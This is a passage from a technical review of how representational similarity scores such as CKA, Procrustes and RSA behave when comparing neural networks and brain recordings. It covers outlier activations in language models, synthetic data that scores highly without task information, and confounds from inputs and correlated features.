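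Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not study CKA, but the earlier formula for shared outliers can be used to estimate the effect. Suppose a researcher compares two unrelated models on all the tokens of many 512-token texts, and each model's layer has a participation ratio of 25 when the first tokens are excluded. If the first tokens lie 30 typical vector lengths away from the rest, in the same direction for every text, CKA is about 0.99, even though the models have in common only which token is the outlier. At 100 lengths, CKA is 0.9999.

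A measurement in two current models fits this prediction. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a small language model to imitate a larger one. Before any such training, the middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B reached a linear CKA of 0.99, although the smaller model solved 24.5 per cent of the problems on a mathematics test and the larger one 82.9 per cent.

Models from one family might represent text similarly but use those representations with different success, so the difference in test results does not prove the score wrong. Better evidence came from removing the 1 per cent of dimensions with the largest average activations (20 of 2,048 in the smaller model and 25 of 2,560 in the larger). With all dimensions, the middle layers were almost indistinguishable, and the best match for each of the smaller model's layers 1 to 15 was layer 6 of the larger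 model. Without the extreme dimensions, the best matches moved closer to layers at the same relative depth, and the two models' last layers scored only 0.38.

Outliers might also explain an older result. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) found a block of similar middle layers in Pythia-6.9B, and high scores between that model's middle layers and those of two smaller Pythia models. Pythia-6.9B also has massive activations in its middle layers, but the paper did not test whether they caused the block. Pythia-2.8B had low scores with the other Pythia models, so sharing a model family does not guarantee a high score.

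### The choice of tokens matters

Whether massive activations affect a score depends on which tokens the researcher includes. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded activations for selected words in 25 models. The largest values reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found huge activations at the first token in the same Llama model.

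A likely explanation is that Llama places a special marker before the first word, and its massive activations fall on that marker, which Li and Subramani did not record. Qwen2.5 normally adds no such marker, so its massive activations can fall on an actual word. If so, a comparison based on words alone would include Qwen2.5's outliers but leave out Llama's.

Averaging the activations over each text does not reliably solve the problem. If the first token's activation has 1,000 times the typical norm, it adds 10 times the typical norm to the average for a 100-token text, but only 5 times for a 200-token text. When texts vary in length, the largest component in both models may therefore track text length, which would make CKA high.

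The size of outliers can also depend on a network's architecture. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared a standard Pythia-410M with a version whose attention layers have gates that control how much of their output passes through. The largest activation was 17,536 in the standard model and 378 in the gated one. CKA between two such models could be low because only one has an enormous activation at the first token, even if they represent all other tokens alike.

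### Removing or rescaling the outliers

The simplest fix is to leave out the extreme dimensions. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how typing errors and other corruptions change GPT-2's activations. Before computing CKA between clean and corrupted text, they removed the five dimensions with the highest variance on the clean text. A dimension that becomes extreme only on corrupted text would stay in the comparison. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that massive dimensions substantially inflated cosine similarity between languages in two Gemma-3 models, and set those dimensions to zero before scoring.

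There is no agreed rule for how much to remove. Timkey and van Schijndel tried removing leading principal components instead, and the results depended heavily on how many they removed. When they removed seven, the similarities in RoBERTa's last layer correlated poorly with human judgements of word similarity. Removing only one worked better.

Standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, was the repair that worked best in their tests. It brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements in almost every layer, apart from the early layers of BERT. The last layers of these models had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, but after standardisation they did about as well as the middle layers or better. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had very high variance.

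Standardising the units before computing CKA gives them all the same variance, so no single unit can dominate the score. It also undoes the rescaling of ReLU units described earlier, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor applied to a unit. The two networks with 1,000 units and a CKA of 0.11 would then score 1. Copied units would still distort the score, because each copy keeps its full weight.

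Standardisation also fails when many units share an outlier. If a group of images shifts every unit by the same amount, the units may already have equal variances, in which case standardising them changes nothing. A smaller version of this problem can occur in language models. Suppose 20 of 2,000 dimensions are large for exactly the same tokens. After standardisation they form one component with a variance of 20, which contributes 400 to the sum of squared variances. If the other 1,980 dimensions are uncorrelated, they contribute 1,980. The 20 dimensions, 1 per cent of the total, therefore still have 17 per cent of the weight.

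Standardising units to equal variance also has a drawback, because a unit that carries mostly noise then counts as much as one the network relies on. Standardisation does not always lower scores. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) compared language models using a different score, based on the shape of the cloud of activations. Without standardisation, the scores were surprisingly low, especially for Llama models.

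A network may still need a dimension that has been removed from a comparison. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small language models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the models developed massive activations inside that channel. The paper interprets this as evidence that the activations have a function.

Masking the massive dimensions made the similarity map more informative, but it made training worse. When Yang and colleagues trained the smaller model only to match the larger model's activations, its accuracy on the mathematics test was 11.3 per cent with those dimensions included and 5.6 per cent without them.

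## How can a representation score near 1 while missing task information?

When one component accounts for most of a layer's variance, another representation can score close to 1 by reproducing only that component. The missing components may include information that the task depends on. Cloos et al. (ICLR 2025) tested this by constructing data solely to achieve high similarity scores.

### Turning random noise into a high score

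Cloos and colleagues started with a reference recording of brain activity and a table of random numbers of the same size. They calculated how a small change to each number would affect the similarity score, then adjusted all the numbers in the direction that raised it. They repeated this until the score reached a set value near 1. Along the way, they checked whether a linear classifier could decode a task variable, such as which object category a monkey was looking at, from the synthetic data.

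They used five published recordings from monkeys:

| Brain area | Rows × columns | Task variable |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | 1,080 × 448 | attend to colour or motion |
| Frontal eye field | 462 × 278 | attend to colour or motion |
| Motor cortex | 3,910 × 141 | eight directions of reaching |
| Inferior temporal cortex | 3,200 × 168 | eight object categories |
| Visual areas V1 and V2 | 270 × 205 | texture or noise image |

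In the first two experiments, monkeys saw moving coloured dots and a cue told them which property to judge. The columns for those two recordings are principal components that together keep 99 per cent of the variance, while the columns for the other three are neurons.

Cloos and colleagues measured the similarity score at which decoding accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to the accuracy for the real recording. For the prefrontal recording, that score ranged from under 0.5 to almost 1, depending on which of six similarity measures they optimised. It also varied between recordings. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal data, but the frontal eye field data required more than 0.8.

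Some of the variation between measures comes from their scales. The angular Procrustes score is a rescaled version of NBS:

$$\text{angular Procrustes score}=1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\mathrm{NBS})$$

A value of 0.5 on this scale corresponds to an NBS of 0.71, and 0.8 corresponds to 0.95, so two measures can have very different thresholds even if they always rank representations in the same order. The difference between recordings is harder to dismiss because it appears within a single measure.

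The failure was clearest for the frontal eye field recording. With both CKA and unregularised linear regression, the synthetic data reached scores near 1, but its decoding accuracy stayed below that of the real recording. A CKA score of exactly 1 would rule this out, because the synthetic data would then be a rotated and rescaled copy of the recording.

Regression without cross-validation also gives a high score on this recording before any optimisation, because a regression on 278 columns of pure noise explains about 60 per cent of the variance in 462 rows.

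The synthetic data may still have contained some information about the task variable despite the lower decoding accuracy. Cloos and colleagues fitted a separate classifier at each of 11 time steps, with only 42 experimental conditions for training and testing, so the classifiers could have missed a signal that was weak relative to the leftover noise.

### Why small components cost so little

Cloos and colleagues explain the failure with the result given earlier. When noise of equal variance replaces component $k$, CKA falls by about $\lambda_k^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ and NBS by about $\lambda_k/\sum_i\lambda_i$. Both formulas come from comparing the damaged copy with the original, component by component.

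In the component formula for CKA, each undamaged component of the copy has a squared cosine of 1 with its original and 0 with every other component. The noise has a squared cosine of roughly $1/n$ with each original component, which is near zero for many inputs. The numerator therefore loses $\lambda_k^2$, while the denominator stays at $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$.

For NBS, $X^\top Y$ is nearly diagonal when written in terms of the principal components. Its diagonal entries are $\lambda_i$ for each undamaged component and roughly zero for the damaged component $k$, so the sum of its singular values falls by only $\lambda_k$.

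Both formulas closely matched the scores that Cloos and colleagues measured when they damaged components of the five recordings.

Suppose a layer has four components that hold 80, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of the variance, and the second encodes the task variable. The squared shares add up to 0.655, and the second component contributes 0.01 of that. Replacing this component with noise lowers CKA by only $0.01/0.655$, or about 0.015. The table also gives angular CKA, which rescales CKA the way the angular Procrustes score rescales NBS.

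| Replaced with noise | Linear CKA | Angular CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third component (5%) | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Second component (10%) | 0.985 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Second, third and fourth (20%) | 0.977 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| First component (80%) | 0.023 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

CKA stays at 0.977 even when three of the four components are noise. The angular scores fall faster because the arccosine is steep near 1. That makes small losses easier to see, but angular CKA still ranks representations in the same order as CKA.

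As described earlier, the CKA score of 0.985 is the average agreement between linear readouts from the two layers over random tasks. Most of that average comes from the first component, and the readouts barely agree on the one task carried by the second. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could compare readouts on a fixed task instead. For a list of target values $z$, the agreement is proportional to $z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z$, which is close to zero here if $z$ follows the second component.

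Variance also affects the order in which the optimised noise captures each component. Cloos and colleagues showed this in a two-dimensional example by gradually reducing the variance of the second component. When the variances were equal, the optimised data captured both components at similar scores under every measure. As the second component's variance shrank, data optimised for CKA or linear regression captured it only at very high scores, while data optimised for angular Procrustes captured it much earlier.

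One reason is that gradient ascent on CKA's numerator strengthens component $k$ at a rate proportional to $\lambda_k$ times the amount of it already present, so large components grow first. For NBS, the rate is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ and does not depend on the amount present. If one component has a sixteenth of another's variance, it grows 16 times more slowly under CKA (for equal starting amounts) and 4 times more slowly under NBS. These rates are approximate for the experiments, whose optimiser rescales each step.

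The real recordings showed the same pattern. When Cloos and colleagues replaced them with random Gaussian data that had the same variance along each component, the components appeared at nearly the same scores. The result therefore depends mainly on how variance is distributed rather than on anything specific to neurons.

### Does a high Procrustes score guarantee a high CKA score?

Cloos and colleagues tested which combinations of scores are possible by optimising synthetic data towards a grid of paired targets, such as a CKA of 0.9 and an angular Procrustes score of 0.3. With the frontal eye field recording as the reference, a high angular Procrustes score always came with a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could occur with a wide range of angular Procrustes scores.

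This relation does not hold for all data. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) proved in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that CKA is at least $\mathrm{NBS}^2/r$, where $r$ is the smaller of the two kernel matrices' ranks. An angular Procrustes score of 0.9 corresponds to an NBS of 0.988, so with a rank of 278 the theorem guarantees only that CKA is above 0.003.

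Adding one new component to a copy of a layer shows when the two scores separate. If the new component's variance is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the layer's original total, then

$$\mathrm{NBS}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{PR}(X)}}$$

At an angular Procrustes score of 0.9, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.025, and CKA is 0.99 if the original participation ratio is 25 but 0.78 if it is 1,000. The participation ratio of the frontal eye field data cannot exceed 278, the number of components, so this change cannot reduce CKA below 0.92. The rescaled 1,000-unit networks described earlier are a more extreme case, with an angular Procrustes score of 0.76 and a CKA of 0.11.

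Harvey and colleagues also proved a one-way relation between NBS and the distance between kernel matrices. Scale each matrix so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and let $D$ be the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. Let $R$ be the effective number of dimensions in which the matrices differ. In terms of NBS, their result is

$$\frac{4(1-\mathrm{NBS})^2}{R}\;\le\;D^2\;\le\;\frac{4(1-\mathrm{NBS}^2)}{R}$$

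If NBS is near 1, $D$ must be small. A small $D$ guarantees a high NBS only when $R$ is small, because slight differences across many separate dimensions barely increase $D$ but can produce a large Procrustes distance. Harvey and colleagues say this formalises the finding of Cloos and colleagues. It does so only partly, because $D$ is also small for two unrelated layers that spread their variance over many components, and the CKA between such layers can be close to zero.

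The reverse relation does hold when the score is very close to 1. *Contravariance Theory* proves that near-perfect linear CKA guarantees both high Procrustes similarity and accurate prediction by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. How close the score must be depends on the size of the component that matters. If a component holds 1 per cent of the variance in a layer otherwise like the example above, replacing it with noise leaves CKA at about 0.9998.

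### Regularised and cross-validated regression

Linear regression weights each component by its variance, not its squared variance, so failing to predict a component lowers the score by exactly that component's share of the variance. A model that predicts everything except a task variable with 2 per cent of the variance still scores 0.98.

Cross-validation prevents a regression from scoring well by fitting noise, and ridge regularisation limits the size of the weights, but neither increases a small component's effect on the score. Cloos and colleagues tested several penalty strengths on the frontal eye field recording, with cross-validation across experimental conditions. For some strengths, synthetic data with scores near 1 still encoded the task variables less well than the recording did.

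In the joint optimisation, an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 guaranteed an even higher score for unregularised regression, but did not guarantee any minimum score for the regularised, cross-validated version. This may be because ridge regression with a fixed penalty depends on the overall scale of the activations, which Procrustes similarity ignores. If a perfect copy of a recording is shrunk far enough, predicting the original from it requires very large weights, which the penalty prevents.

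### Deleting components from a language model

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran a similar test on BERT, a 2018 language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and tested how well a linear classifier could tell positive sentences from negative ones using the remaining activations. With all 768 components, the classifier was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for chance.

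A similarity measure counted as detecting the damage once its distance between the original and the reduced layer exceeded its average distance between BERT models that differed only in their random seed. The third measure in the table, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), gives small components more influence than the other two do.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
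|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

More than half of the classifier's advantage over chance had disappeared before CKA detected anything.

Deleting a component lowers the scores even less than replacing it with noise, because deletion adds nothing to the representation. CKA becomes the square root of the share of variance that remains when each component's variance is squared before summing, and NBS becomes the square root of the share of total variance that remains. In the four-component example, deleting the second component gives a CKA of 0.992 and an NBS of 0.95.

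The detection point depends partly on the baseline. If a measure assigns large distances to different random seeds, more damage is needed to exceed those distances. Ding and colleagues therefore also ran a test without a threshold. They took ten BERT models, made 14 versions of each with different numbers of components deleted, and compared every version with the one that had the highest classifier accuracy. For the last layer, the rank correlation between distance and loss of accuracy was 0.96 for PWCCA, 0.93 for Procrustes and 0.77 for CKA.

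CKA's weakness is specific to information in small components. It did better when the representations came from different layers of undamaged models, where its rank correlation with differences in accuracy on the same sentiment task was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for PWCCA.

### Is optimised noise too artificial?

Ordinary training procedures don't optimize a network to resemble a brain recording under CKA, so the synthetic data may be unlike the representations in any trained network. The data are still counterexamples to the claim that a high score guarantees task information, but they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Evidence on that has to come from networks trained for other purposes.

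In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and reported them through the same kind of output. However, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 per cent.

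With those shares, replacing the hard feature with noise would lower CKA by at most 0.01 if the feature occupied a single component. A network that never learned half of its task could therefore score almost the same as one that learned all of it. In RSA comparisons, networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one.

The difference in variance arises partly because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. But easier features do not always take up more variance. In ResNets, shape took up more variance than colour in images of single objects, although colour was easier to learn.

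Ding and colleagues also studied unaltered networks. They used 100 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models were fine-tuned from the same starting model with different random seeds. They performed similarly on ordinary test sentences. On a harder set, in which two sentences share their words but the second does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent.

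Ding and colleagues measured similarity on ordinary sentences and checked whether it predicted these differences. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.19 for CKA, 0.47 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA. In two middle layers, CKA had a slightly higher correlation than the other two. All three measures did poorly on two other sets of difficult sentences, with average correlations below 0.25, so using Procrustes does not solve the problem in general.

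*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in chat versions of LLaMA 2, changes in CKA from layer to layer mostly followed changes in the top three principal components, or the top four in one case. This evidence is correlational and does not show whether the smaller components contained information the models needed.

The practical effect can also be modest. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured how well brain regions align when people look at scenes. CKA scores were higher than RSA scores for a region of visual cortex with a few dominant components, and lower for early visual cortex. But the two measures correlated at 0.91 across regions, and the overall pattern of connections between regions was the same with either measure.

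### Could the small components be noise?

If small components contain only noise, a score should ignore them, so CKA's emphasis on large components is an advantage. Brain recordings contain such components. When Cloos and colleagues removed the smallest components from the prefrontal recording, decoding accuracy rose slightly.

Giving small components more weight can also make a similarity score more sensitive to noise. PWCCA scored layer 7 of one BERT model as more similar to every other layer of its own network than to layer 7 of a model trained from another random seed. CKA distinguished layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first. If models trained from different seeds are nearly the same, most of what PWCCA measured was noise. But the seed also affected how the fine-tuned models handled difficult sentences, and PWCCA predicted those differences best.

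Low variance alone therefore does not show that a component is unimportant. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference between a network's activations with and without the hard feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of it. This changed the network's answer about the hard feature for every input without changing its answers about the easy one. Changing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change to the activations than changing the answer about the easy one. When they instead kept only the top two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one, and it did not improve until they kept at least four.

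Similarity can also be defined without reference to variance. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls two representations similar if neither adds any information about the input once the other is known. Under this definition, stretching a component doesn't affect similarity, but replacing even a small component with noise does. Because the definition also counts information irrelevant to the task, two networks that solve a task equally well can still fail to meet it.

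## Do networks that work in different ways receive high scores?

Networks can also receive high scores without being designed to, even when one has never been trained. Davari and colleagues compared three versions of a nine-layer image classifier. One learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. Another was trained on the same images with random labels, which it could only memorise. The third kept its random starting weights.

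In the early layers, CKA between the classifying network and each of the other two was high. The scores were also high for networks that started from different seeds, so shared starting weights do not explain the result. The experiment used a debiased version of CKA, so bias from having few inputs does not explain it either.

Davari and colleagues then looked at the filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image. In the first two layers, the three networks' filters looked completely different. The researchers also fitted linear classifiers, called linear probes, to these layers' activations and tested them on CIFAR-10 images. The probes' accuracy showed that layers with high CKA scores did not necessarily have equally useful features.

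The probes are stronger evidence than the filters. Rotating a set of filters into new combinations of one another changes how every filter looks, but rotations don't affect CKA. Filters can therefore look different even when a CKA of 1, measured before the activation function, is correct.

### How the inputs alone can produce a high score

Random weights largely preserve the similarities between inputs. Suppose each of a layer's $p$ units computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with independent random weights and no activation function. When $p$ is large, the inner product of two images' activations is approximately proportional to the inner product of the images. The layer's kernel matrix is therefore a noisy copy of the pixels' kernel matrix, up to scale, and the noise shrinks as $p$ grows.

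Let $X_0$ be the centred table of pixel values. For two such layers $X_1$ and $X_2$ with independent weights,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X_1,X_2)\approx\frac{p}{p+\mathrm{PR}(X_0)+1}$$

and the CKA between either layer and the pixels is roughly the square root of that. Photographs tend to have a low participation ratio, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and a few broad patterns of light and dark account for much of the variance. With 64 units and a participation ratio of 5, two random layers score about 0.91. If the inputs had a participation ratio of 50, the same layers would score 0.56.

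The effect persists when ReLUs are added. For many random ReLU units without biases, the average inner product between two images' activations depends only on the images' lengths and the angle between them, so two wide random layers approach the same kernel matrix. This similarity comes from real structure in the images, unlike the chance similarity that arises when units greatly outnumber inputs.

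The high score correctly reflects that both layers give similar images similar representations. But an untrained network would have scored nearly as high, so the score does not show that the two networks learned the same features during training.

### Regressing out the similarity of the inputs

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed a correction. They subtract from each layer's kernel matrix $K$ the part that the pixels' kernel matrix $K_0$ can predict:

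$$\tilde K=K-\alpha K_0,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}(K_0)_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K_0)_{ij}^2}$$

The result usually has some negative eigenvalues, which a valid kernel matrix cannot have, so they set these to zero before computing CKA. For RSA, they make the same subtraction from the distance tables and skip the eigenvalue step.

Leaving that step aside, the corrected CKA is a partial correlation. If two layers have a CKA of $a$ and $b$ with the pixels and $c$ with each other, it equals

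$$\frac{c-ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

For the two random layers without activation functions, $c$ is about $ab$, so the corrected score is about zero. Two layers that each score 0.90 with the pixels and 0.95 with each other still have a corrected score of 0.74.

Cui and colleagues showed this problem in the first layer of ResNet-18 image classifiers, using 20 CIFAR-10 images. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained one, with separate noise for each network. The random networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair scored 0.72.

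The remaining 0.43 may contain little real similarity. Setting negative eigenvalues to zero makes unrelated matrices more alike, because it leaves them all with only positive or zero eigenvalues. For two large random symmetric matrices, this step raises the cosine from 0 to about 0.36. A corrected score therefore needs to be compared with the corrected scores of unrelated networks.

They also ran larger tests:

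- **Trained or random.** They compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks.
- **Added noise.** They added increasing noise to a network and checked whether the score fell consistently across 19 kinds of image corruption.
- **Fine-tuning.** They checked whether models changed more when researchers fine-tuned them on data less like the original training data.
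- **Accuracy.** They checked whether networks with similar scores had similar accuracy on corrupted images.

The first two rows of the table give the share of successful cases, averaged over the network's layers, and the others give rank correlations.

| Test | CKA | Corrected CKA | RSA | Corrected RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained or random | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Added noise | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
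| Fine-tuning, four languages | −0.231 | 0.717 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning, four image styles | 0.675 | 0.751 | – | – |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 | – | – |

The correction helped most in early layers. In the third and fourth of eight blocks, corrected CKA distinguished every trained pair from the random pairs, while ordinary CKA distinguished none. After the fourth block, no score distinguished any trained pair from the random pairs. The large improvement for languages is less certain because each correlation ranks only four languages. The correction barely improved the prediction of accuracy.

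Cui and colleagues expect ordinary and corrected CKA to lead to similar conclusions when all the networks process the same dataset, as in comparisons of random seeds or architectures. The correction assumes that input similarity adds linearly to what the network contributes, which is less plausible in deeper layers. Regressing out the previous layer instead of the input improved detection in deep blocks, but it discards what earlier layers have computed. In some neuroscience studies, the structure of the inputs is itself of interest, so it should stay in the comparison.

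Early layers can remain similar after the correction. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) used corrected CKA and found almost identical representations in its models' initial layers and less similar ones in later layers.

### Networks that look alike because of one easy feature

Regressing out the pixels does not help when two networks share one learned feature and differ in everything else. In the small networks described earlier, which were trained on an easy and a hard feature, the easy one accounted for about ten times as much variance, although the networks computed both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues then tested how this imbalance affects RSA between networks.

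They trained five networks on each of several pairs of easy or hard features and compared the networks with RSA, using Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation. If RSA scores reflected the tasks, networks trained on the same pair would score highest, and networks with one feature in common would score higher than networks with none.

Two networks that both computed only the hard odd-or-even sums could get a lower similarity score with each other than each did with a network that computed only easy features. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues report the same result when the easy and hard tasks use the same input units.

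One reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, unlike an easy linear feature. The two families of XOR solutions described earlier are an example. Different solutions can discard different information in the hidden layer, and then no mapping perfectly converts one representation into the other.

A simplified calculation shows how this reverses the scores. Suppose that simple information about the inputs accounts for 50 per cent of the squared length of each hard-task network's centred distance table, hard features that both hard-task networks represent alike account for 5 per cent, and patterns unique to each network account for 45 per cent. An easy-task network's table contains only the simple information. If these parts are uncorrelated, two hard-task networks have an RSA score of $0.50+0.05=0.55$. A hard-task network and an easy-task network score $\sqrt{0.50}\approx0.71$,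 because only one table contains unshared patterns.

This also affects comparisons with brains. Researchers often take the agreement between individuals as a noise ceiling, the highest score they could expect from a model. In the example, the ceiling would be 0.55, and a model that solved none of the hard tasks would exceed it. Lampinen and colleagues warn that some of the variation researchers treat as noise may come from important computations that each individual represents differently.

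Factors other than difficulty and learning order also affect which feature dominates. In the 2024 experiments, features present in 10 per cent of the training data took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of it. In transformers, features that appeared earlier in the model's output usually took up more variance. When networks were trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, hard features eventually took up slightly more variance than easy ones. Because the imbalance depends on the training set-up, researchers cannot correct for it by assuming that simple features always dominate.

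A different score would not easily solve the problem. RSA gave similar results with cosine and Euclidean distances. Weighting every dimension equally would amplify noise. It would also count dimensions that the outputs don't use, since a network with two yes-or-no outputs uses at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer to produce them.

These findings suggest that so many networks and brains may appear to converge because they agree mainly on the features that dominate their representations. Lampinen and colleagues also consider another, more favourable explanation, that efficient computation and learning push different systems towards similar solutions. High RSA scores alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

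### Images in which different features go together

A set of images can also make two different features indistinguishable. Suppose one network encodes only whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and another only whether it is black or white. If every cat in the set is black and every dog is white, their linear CKA is 1. If the set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and 90 per cent of the cats are black and 90 per cent of the dogs are white, the features have a correlation of 0.8 and the score is $0.8^2=0.64$. If half of each species is black and half is white, the score is 0.

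With more categories, two networks that use different features can receive a high score if those features produce similar distances between categories. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a second-order confound. For example, one system might represent an object's shape and another how its surface reflects light. If objects with similar shapes also reflect light similarly, the two systems will produce similar distances between objects.

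To test this with trained networks, researchers fine-tuned a VGG-16 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart it represented the ten classes. They then added one pixel to every image, in a position that depended on the image's class. By searching over positions, they found arrangements in which the distances between the classes' pixels had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the distances between the classes in the network's representations.

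Networks trained on the altered images learned to rely on the pixel. They classified altered test images perfectly but were close to chance when the pixel was missing. The original network ignored the pixel and performed equally well with and without it. Still, on the altered images, the RSA score between the original network and a network that relied on the pixel was close to the score between two normally trained networks.

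Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, of two macaques. The animals had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. The researchers added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels and arranged its positions to match the distances between categories in the recordings. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkey data as well as a network trained on natural images did.

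In these two experiments, the researchers designed the images to produce the match. There were also only 28 distances to match between the eight categories, so a suitable arrangement was not hard to find. A final experiment used human brain recordings, 92 test images in six categories, and a more natural arrangement of the pixels. The researchers placed the pixels for animate things close together and those for inanimate things elsewhere, with faces closer to other faces than to bodies. They did not use the brain data to choose the positions. Networks that relied on these pixels still matched the human data as well as normally trained networks did, while random positions gave significantly lower scores.

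This makes accidental matches more plausible, because many features follow such a hierarchy. For example, cats and dogs are more similar to each other than to an aeroplane in shape, in colour and in texture.

However, a weakness of the comparisons with brains is that the monkeys and people were recorded viewing the original images, without the patches or pixels. When the patch-reading networks processed the same unaltered images as the monkeys, their scores were low. In a real study, a confound would have to be in the images that both systems processed, as it was in the experiment with two networks. Dujmović and colleagues also say that their results do not show whether confounds explain any published similarity between networks and brains.

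There is also a philosophical objection that if a representation consists only of the similarities between its contents, two systems with the same distance table represent the images alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the agreement still depends on which images the researcher chose, and that most neuroscientists want to know which properties of the world a system responds to. Grujičić (2024) similarly argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA cannot establish that a network explains how the brain recognises objects.

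### Do better stimuli solve the problem?

One possible remedy is to choose images that separate the competing features. In the simulations, removing the telltale pixel exposed the difference between the networks, and so did training with pixel positions unrelated to the distances between classes.

Dujmović and colleagues give a simpler example with two clusters of points. One system measures similarity by the distance between points, the other by the angle between them at the origin. With clusters centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters differ on both measures, and the systems' similarity tables are highly correlated. With clusters centred at (1, 1) and (8, 8), the distance between the centres is the same but the angle is zero, and the correlation is low. Testing the systems on only the first dataset would miss this difference between them.

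It is hard to know which features to separate, and natural photographs contain too many for researchers to balance them all. Regressing out pixel similarity would not reliably remove a hidden confound either, since altering one pixel barely changes the pixels' kernel matrix. Dujmović and colleagues therefore recommend testing on more varied datasets, running controlled experiments and using images on which competing models make different predictions. A 2024 workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, goes further and argues that researchers need to manipulate images to remove the confounds before using RSA to compare networks with people.

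Another approach produces the relevant images without anyone having to name the confound. Starting from random noise, a researcher adjusts an image until one network represents it almost exactly as it represents a chosen photograph. The new image keeps the features that affect the network's representation, while its other features can vary. In the cats and dogs example, images made for the species network would keep the species but have arbitrary colours, so CKA between the species network and the colour network would fall towards 0.

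Jones and colleagues used images of this kind with CKA in 2022. Results from this method can depend on which network generates the images, because one network may ignore something that the other uses. The images can also look nothing like photographs, so a low score may partly reflect how the second network handles unfamiliar inputs.

Better stimuli also do not automatically remove the bias towards dominant features. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy and hard features were statistically independent, so the dataset did not confound them. A researcher who knew which feature dominated could remove the easy feature's variance by holding it constant. But with the variance shares reported earlier, this would only raise the hard feature's share from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

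### Different cues and circuits in recent work

Networks that work in different ways can also score well on model stitching, which tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers connect the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trainable layer, then test whether the combined network still works. Smith and colleagues showed in 2025 that stitching can succeed even when the two networks were trained to rely on different visual cues.

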